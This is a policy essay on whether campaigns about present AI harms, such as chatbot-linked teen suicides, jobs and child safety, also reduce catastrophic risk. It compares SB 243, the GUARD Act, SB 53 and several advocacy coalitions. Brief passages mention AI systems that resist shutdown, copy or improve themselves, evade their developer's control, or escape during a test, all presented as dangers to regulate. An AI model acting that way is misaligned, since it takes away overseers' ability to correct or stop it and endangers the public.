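The declaration has 33 principles in five groups. Many concern things that AI already does or might soon do to ordinary people, such as exploiting children, encouraging addiction, misusing personal data or posing as human. One principle would require companies to test whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, as they would test a drug.

Four principles, all in the group called "Keeping Humans in Charge", deal specifically with systems that people might be unable to control:

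| Principle | What it demands |
|---|---|
| No Superintelligence Race | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| Off-Switch | A way for operators to shut powerful systems down promptly |
| No Reckless Architectures | No systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves on their own, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction |
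| Independent Oversight | Review before development begins, by a body with the power to say no, wherever it isn't obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system |

These demands go much further than California's SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report. A fifth principle combines both concerns, calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

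*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns in its preamble of a "race to replace" people as friends, carers, workers and decision-makers. It never uses the word "extinction". The phrase "race to replace" can describe a chatbot replacing a teenager's friends, a company replacing its staff, or a machine taking control from humanity. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, used the phrase in the announcement and then spoke about harm to children, lost jobs and the power of billionaires.

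This wording allowed a teachers' union to sign a document that would prohibit superintelligence, but it also makes the signature harder to interpret. Signatories to the New Orleans text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. An organisation could therefore sign because of the passages on children and privately consider the ban on superintelligence far-fetched.

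In a statement explaining its support, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorses the spirit of the principles and repeats the titles of their five groups, including "Keeping Humans in Charge". It then says that work must be central to any debate about AI and lists eight policies, among them collective bargaining, copyright protection and guardrails in the workplace. None of the eight mentions superintelligence. This is what one would expect of a labour organisation with its own agenda and a limited staff, and it suggests that unions gained a new ally on jobs from the declaration more than they took up a new cause.

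*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, similarly notes that new allies in the wider coalition don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. These allies include Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders, who FLI's head of communications, Ben Cumming, said were all "fighting for the same thing". The article also quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability. She thinks the money flowing to AI safety groups and their opponents has polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

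Bannon, Beck and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, had already signed FLI's 2025 petition, which was about superintelligence alone, so the new emphasis on families and work does not by itself explain the coalition's breadth. The declaration added organisations, especially unions, churches and parents' groups, which have members to mobilise and lobbyists of their own. Present harms seem to have mattered more in winning over institutions than in winning over famous people, who can sign a petition without consulting a board or a membership.

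FLI published polling of 1,004 likely voters with the declaration. Sixty-nine percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until companies prove it safe, slightly fewer than the 73 percent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. So the ban was popular without the child safety demands. But survey respondents could support both, while unions and churches have to choose which one gets their staff's time.

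### ControlAI moved the other way

ControlAI, a British non-profit, campaigned on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, took up a present harm in early 2024, and later went back to those risks. In February 2024 it asked legislators to ban deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) by making every company involved in producing them responsible. A coalition called the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes followed in March. ControlAI says the coalition consisted mostly of organisations from outside the AI risk field, which is what a group hoping to recruit established NGOs would want. Sixty-four legislators from across the United Kingdom endorsed the ban.

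By 2026 ControlAI's website listed deepfakes under previous work. Its new campaign calls for a ban on superintelligence and opens with the warning that AI could cause human extinction. By June, more than 60 British parliamentarians supported the campaign and 140,000 people had signed its statement.

ControlAI therefore reports about as much support in parliament for its most alarming demand as it had for a ban on deepfakes. If legislators responded only to present harms, the second campaign, a direct warning, should have done much worse. The comparison is rough because ControlAI counted its own supporters both times, the deepfake total includes members of devolved legislatures, and AI was far more prominent by 2026. The organisation also had two more years to make contacts, some of them perhaps through the deepfake campaign. Still, this is the nearest thing to a case of one group trying both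 approaches on similar people.

The supporters featured on ControlAI's campaign page are individuals, including former defence secretary Lord Browne, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several AI researchers. The page features none of the organisations that had joined ControlAI against deepfakes. A legislator can move to another cause by signing a statement, but an organisation that campaigns against fake sexual images still has victims to help, and has little reason to follow an ally that changes subject.

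ControlAI has reached a larger audience through paid collaborations and sponsorship than through its own videos. Its YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total when the Washington Post wrote about it, while a single paid collaboration reached 1.6 million. An episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow had 1.8 million views, but the channel's Hank Green said afterwards that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". Like the unions that signed the declaration, he helped spread the message but did not take up the cause.

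### Has any established NGO adopted catastrophic risk?

When Human Rights Watch took up the issue of autonomous weapons in 2012, it wrote a report, called for a ban in its own name and recruited other organisations to a campaign. Signing someone else's declaration requires none of this. An organisation can sign after one meeting, keep its staff on existing work and never mention the subject again. Its signature can still show legislators that a ban on superintelligence has respectable supporters, and it gives people inside the organisation a precedent to cite if they later want to do more.

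It is hard to find an established NGO that signed a declaration on catastrophic risk and then campaigned on the issue. Parents Rise signed one that would prohibit superintelligence, but the parents went on lobbying for the Kids Online Safety Act. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute turned to labor issues. Public Citizen has long confronted companies and would be well placed to lead a campaign on catastrophic risk, but it too appears here only as a supporter of the declaration. Movement between the two causes has mostly gone the other way, with FLI taking up the concerns of parents and workers.

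The clearest example of crossover from an established movement to catastrophic risk is an individual, Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March. In August 2026 he became head of Humans in Control, which the researcher Vael Gates had founded in January to build a grassroots movement on AI. The group talks about jobs, data centres, scams and child safety as well as catastrophic risks, and it wants an international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Its nearer-term aim is to make AI an issue in the 2028 presidential election.

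Warnow became concerned about advanced AI before he joined, so present harms may have had little to do with his decision. He brings years of organising experience to the issue, but not 350.org's members, money or name. Humans in Control had to start recruiting volunteers itself, and says it is too early to tell whether they will stay.

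## Would wins on present harms reduce catastrophic risk?

A teachers' union can reduce catastrophic risk without taking it up as a cause. If unions and bereaved parents win chatbot laws that also restrain more dangerous systems, their reasons for wanting those laws hardly matter. Carry-over is the extent to which a law or institution won by campaigning on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk. Some carry-over is hard to predict, such as whether a first law makes a second easier to pass, but much of it depends on the law's wording, which anyone can read.

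### From a chatbot death to a safety test

Trippenbach and colleagues, who found that messages about jobs and children did better in tests than messages about extinction, also explain how wins on present harms might reduce catastrophic risk. People worry separately about misinformation, their work and their children's attachment to chatbots, rather than seeing AI as one issue with one solution. When enough of them complain at once, politicians face what the paper calls "policy demand" and may pass measures that go beyond the original complaints.

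The paper's main example is anger over suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to four kinds of measure:

- safety tests before a company releases a model
- independent audits
- rules on liability
- transparency requirements, with protection for whistleblowers

To find out whether a chatbot encourages suicide, an inspector needs access to the model, the right to see the company's records and enough expertise to understand them. An inspector with all that could also check whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

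Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually became one political cause, though they treat the comparison as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. American air pollution law is a closer precedent. Congress was mainly concerned with dirty air when it passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, but it defined "air pollutant" so broadly that the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the term covered greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency already had the scientists and lawyers to act on the ruling. Extending the law to greenhouse gases took 37 years and depended on that broad definition, and the court has since limited what the agency may do.

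Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that reform might stop at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which would "pacify public concern" without giving anyone the capacity to regulate AI. To prevent this, campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as a reason for wider regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues still call mobilisation around everyday harms necessary. This is doubtful, because California enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, in September 2025, two weeks before its law on companion chatbots. News of Adam Raine's death that August may have helped both bills, but legislators did not need to pass the chatbot law first.

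### What California's chatbot law requires

State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the chatbot law, SB 243, cited the suicide of a Florida teenager as a reason for it. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators who offer these chatbots to people in California must tell them that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish the details. They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep sexual images from them.

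Most of these duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 therefore contains some transparency and liability provisions. It doesn't require companies to test chatbots before release, and it doesn't protect whistleblowers or provide for outside audits. *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version from that July, describes regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary of the findings. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that audits would be expensive for general-purpose models and would do little to reduce risk.

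Those audits would have checked only whether operators obeyed the chatbot rules, so they would not have detected whether a model could help with a biological weapon. But California would have needed firms able to audit AI companies, and those companies would have become used to being audited. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for this kind of carry-over.

The July version would also have made operators count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would have shown how the product behaves. The enacted law has them count how often they showed a user a crisis notice, which mainly measures how often they followed the law.

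SB 243 also did not create a regulator that understands AI. According to the legislature's analysis, the Department of Public Health expected to handle the data with its existing staff. Those staff know about suicide prevention, which is the right expertise for this data but would be little help with an AI system that evades its developer's control.

### The GUARD Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Hawley's later proposed replacement, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would make companies verify the age of everyone who uses an AI companion and bar anyone under 18. Every consumer chatbot would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it isn't human, and none could claim to be a licensed professional. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while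 knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it draws minors into sexual conversations or urges them to commit suicide or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, with several bereaved parents in the room, as Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports. The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May, and the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor lists no floor vote.

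Congress also has competing proposals. Nhando's *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (2026) compares the GUARD Act with the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental controls and consent instead of a ban. In June the House passed a broader package on children's online safety, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own, some of them on chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

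The GUARD Act would let the Attorney General write rules to apply its age checks and its ban on AI companions for minors. But a clause expressly bars any rule on the "development, deployment, or general operation" of AI systems beyond the duties and offences already in the act. Future officials therefore could not stretch the law to cover a new danger, the way the Clean Air Act was stretched.

### Three dangerous cases

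The table shows how the main provisions of both laws apply to three cases. In the first, a company uses an unreleased model internally, as OpenAI did before the July attack on Hugging Face. In the second, a company trains a model that may prove dangerous. In the third, someone asks a public chatbot to help make a biological weapon.

| Provision | Unreleased model used inside a company | Training run | Request for help with a biological weapon |
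|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 243:** tell users the chatbot isn't human | No | No | No |
| **SB 243:** maintain and publish a suicide protocol | No | No | No, it covers only suicide and self-harm |
| **SB 243:** protect minors with break reminders and limits on sexual images | No | No | No |
| **SB 243:** report crisis referrals every year | No | No | No |
| **SB 243:** allow injured people to sue over violations | No | No | No, because helping an attacker violates none of the duties above |
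| **GUARD Act:** verify ages and keep minors off AI companions | No | No | Hardly, since an adult attacker would pass the check |
| **GUARD Act:** disclose that the chatbot is neither human nor a professional | No | No | No |
| **GUARD Act:** fine companies whose chatbots urge minors to commit suicide or violence | No | No | Only if the user is a minor and the chatbot urges the attack |

Both laws apply only once a company offers a chatbot to the public. SB 243 exempts bots used only for internal research, and the GUARD Act covers only companies that make a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". These limits make sense in a child safety law, because teenagers can't talk to a model that only employees use. But by the time a company offers a model to the public, it has finished training it and may have used it internally for months.

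In the biological case, the attacker may be using exactly the kind of chatbot that these laws regulate, but the laws address how it treats vulnerable users. A company would comply with both laws even if its chatbot disclosed that it was an AI and then helped a healthy adult grow a dangerous virus.

California's SB 53, by contrast, makes large developers report on the risks of models they use internally, because legislators wrote it with catastrophic risk in mind. Naming that risk seems to have given the law the right scope, but the law is still not very strong, since it mostly requires developers to report on their activities rather than limit them.

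### Why the broad provisions disappeared

Legislators weakened or removed the provisions with the most potential to carry over to catastrophic risk. They removed SB 243's audits and narrowed its duty to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. In the July version, this duty applied to every companion chatbot conversation, but by 4 September it applied only if the user might be misled, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the later text. In Congress, the committee limited the GUARD Act's age checks to companion chatbots instead of AI systems generally, Newsmax reports.

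The committee also softened the offence concerning sexual conversations with minors. The earlier draft would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of having such conversations, while the later text requires that the chatbot actually have them. A law on catastrophic risk needs the principle behind the earlier draft, which is that a company can be punished for creating a danger.

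This narrowing probably happens because a clause that applies to many systems costs more companies money, which gives them more reason to lobby against it. Legislators who want to help children can usually drop such a clause without losing the parents' support. An organisation worried about catastrophe would have to insist on it, and would then risk appearing to delay protection for children.

Two texts can't represent every law on present harms, but many other states have copied California's approach. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that this year's bills in states including Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington were largely modelled on SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry. Technology companies had a large part in drafting many of the bills. Some that became law this year exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots,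 so they may do little for children either.

Lawsuits over present harms may help regardless of these statutes, because they can reveal internal records. In the Raine case, as Nhando describes the complaint, ChatGPT flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI also failed to act on warning signs before the July attack. A legal duty for companies to act on their own warnings would cover both failures, if it applied to every model a company runs. SB 243's suicide protocol is a version of that duty limited to one danger.

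### Would narrow fixes satisfy the public?

If chatbots stop encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, many parents will have what they wanted, and legislators can tell voters they have dealt with AI. Companies can also reduce pressure for legislation on their own, as Character.AI did with its age restrictions.

Public demand for action has continued after the first fixes. California legislators soon took up another companion chatbot bill, SB 300, which passed an Assembly committee 12 to 1 in July, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died in 2023, settled with Character.AI in January 2026 but has also worked with Colorado lawmakers on legislation to protect other children. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots.

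But all this activity still concerns chatbots. SB 300 would amend the section of SB 243 that deals with disclosure, suicide protocols and minors. People evidently keep asking for more after winning one law, but the further laws they ask for may be of the same kind.

Opponents have responded much as Trippenbach and colleagues feared. Ambrose (2026), who writes for ITIF, the Washington think tank that attacked Blue Rose's polling, warns legislators against "moral panic" in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at "documented harms". Requiring documented harm is reasonable for chatbots, but the same requirement applied to AI in general would rule out action on any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Campaigners who argue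 only from documented harms may find it hard to reject that requirement later.

A win on chatbots could even be part of a bargain that increases catastrophic risk. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development but still let states enforce general consumer protection laws. Congress could combine that with protections for children, and many parents might reasonably accept the offer. States would then lose the power to pass the laws that matter most for catastrophic risk.

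### When allies want different remedies

Members of a coalition can agree that AI companies behave badly but disagree about what to do. A five-year pause in training more capable systems might protect office workers from replacement, but it would mean fewer jobs for people who build data centres. In California, it would also threaten the AI investment that helped bring the state budget into surplus, and that budget pays for schools. A teachers' union that signed a declaration against racing to superintelligence could therefore have good reasons to oppose a pause.

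The GUARD Act's age checks have already divided groups that might otherwise work together. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation praised the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, objects that even the narrower version threatens privacy and free expression, as The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* reports. An AI safety group that endorsed the bill could lose a potential ally on transparency, and the law would do nothing about catastrophic risk, the group's main concern.

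Hawley is an awkward ally too. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies and said they should not be "colluding any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But rival companies might need such an exemption to slow down together. His distrust of the companies makes him eager to protect children from their products but also opposed to one way of slowing the race.

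Alliances on particular demands are still possible. Unions, privacy groups and people who fear catastrophe could all support independent audits, since each could use the findings. They would probably find it much harder to agree on a pause.

### Using victims for another purpose

Ng criticises campaigners who test messages to see what turns people against AI, and his complaint is more serious when the message is about a child's death. He judges opponents of AI partly by whether they hold a consistent position or promote "whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment". An organisation that campaigned on suicide and then on water use, while discussing extinction in private, would fail that test even if everything it said was true.

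A campaign can answer part of the charge by being open about its motives. If parents know that an ally's main concern is catastrophe and choose to work with it anyway, the ally isn't deceiving them. The Future of Life Institute, whose campaign Megan Garcia endorsed, is open about this. The parents may also have their own reasons to want powerful AI companies under control, and it would be patronising to assume that anyone who recruits them is exploiting them.

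Consent doesn't settle what happens when the interests of the parents and the safety group diverge. Suppose a bill that would protect children immediately can pass only if its sponsors drop the audits. The parents should probably take the deal, while the safety group would rather hold out. If the group had promised to put the families first, it would have to support the weaker bill, and its donors might question how their money was used. A group should not make that promise unless it could accept this outcome.

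### The rights groups' objection

Some human rights advocates object to the larger goal as well as the tactics. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* complains that talk of existential risk has drawn attention away from people AI already harms, such as migrants under surveillance or families denied public services by an automated system. It also notes that many signatories of a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause were building the technology themselves.

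AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin civil rights organisation, makes a more detailed case. Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* says the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. The paper rejects longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now, objecting mainly to a calculation.

**Illustration, with an invented change in risk.** Take the estimate of 10^16 future human lives that Bliss cites. If some action lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected number of lives saved is

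10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10, or ten billion.

That is more than everyone now alive, so by this reasoning the action outweighs any benefit to present people. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probability is a guess, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials. They also argue that the calculation neglects dignity and justice because nobody can quantify them. They say anyone who reasons this way will always rank extinction first, so cooperation with people working on present harms can't be equal.

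The argument is persuasive against people who set priorities by this calculation. But people can worry about an AI catastrophe without counting future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today means an expected 80 million deaths. The 1 percent is a guess, but so are the probabilities behind many precautions, and a rights group could oppose gambling with people's lives without calculating expected deaths.

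Müller and Spielkamp are also concerned about money and influence. They cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and they think companies find distant risks convenient because preventing them doesn't threaten profits today. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe don't reduce public concern about present harms, but they measured opinions rather than budgets, so their finding doesn't resolve this concern. The point about profits is weaker now that some safety groups demand a mandatory pause, which would cost AI companies enormous sums.

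The remedies that rights advocates propose would apply better to catastrophic risk than either chatbot law. An article in Just Security calls for mandatory transparency, bodies able to enforce liability, and human rights impact assessments from a system's design until its withdrawal. A duty that starts at the design stage would cover a model that no consumer has ever used. The groups most suspicious of catastrophic risk as a subject may be more useful allies in reducing it than the child safety groups that have welcomed AI safety campaigners.

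### Does only extinction justify a large enough demand?

Some safety advocates reject reframing because they think people match their demands to the danger they have heard about. Someone who hears that chatbots harm children will ask for safer chatbots. She has no reason to support a treaty that stops governments and companies from building more capable AI, and she may feel misled if the campaign later tells her that the treaty was its aim.

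They also worry that fixing present faults makes it easier to keep building AI. A company that has dealt with suicide, bias and fraud can present its next model as safe, even though those fixes don't show that people could control it. If the underlying problem is that nobody knows how to control very capable systems, a series of successful reforms could leave it unsolved.

SB 243 and the GUARD Act support the first worry, because legislators heard about children and companion chatbots and wrote laws on that subject. ControlAI's experience in the British parliament suggests that a direct warning about catastrophic risk can win supporters.

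But a campaign that openly asks for strong enough measures may not get them. Polling on extinction shows that many people can believe a warning without making it a priority, and winning over a few dozen legislators is far from securing a treaty. An organisation could also state its fear of extinction and still ask for limited measures, such as tests and audits of internal models. Whether a win on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk depends on whether the bill applies to dangerous systems, and a campaign that never mentions those systems has a hard time explaining why it should.

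### Can the two causes strengthen each other?

Concerns about present harms and catastrophe might also reinforce each other. Both involve the same few companies, and addressing either requires officials who understand the technology and can compel those companies to answer questions. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on near-term accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They also describe how human rights violations could lead to disaster by weakening democracies, which then fail to cooperate against existential threats. That chain is as long and as easy to dispute as the ones AI safety groups describe, but anyone who finds it plausible has a reason to care about both causes.

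There are signs of this in practice. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, mostly over children, and also cited the July attack. Parents opposed the attempt to block state AI laws of every kind.

Hawley may be the best example. Five months after his chatbot bill passed committee, he announced legislation to make companies liable when they design AI agents recklessly and the agents cause damage. His examples at the September hearing were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Both are much closer to catastrophic risk than a chatbot that befriends a child. According to MeriTalk, the legislation would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

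It is unclear how much the chatbot campaign influenced Hawley's proposal. He applied the same principle to chatbots and agents, that whoever makes a product should answer for the harm it does, but he also spoke two months after the attack on Hugging Face. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he complained about "all of this talk about the end of the world". Because his proposal depends on how a company designs an agent, it might cover an agent that escapes during a test, while neither chatbot law would. He had not yet introduced a bill when he outlined the proposal, so nobody could check its definitions.
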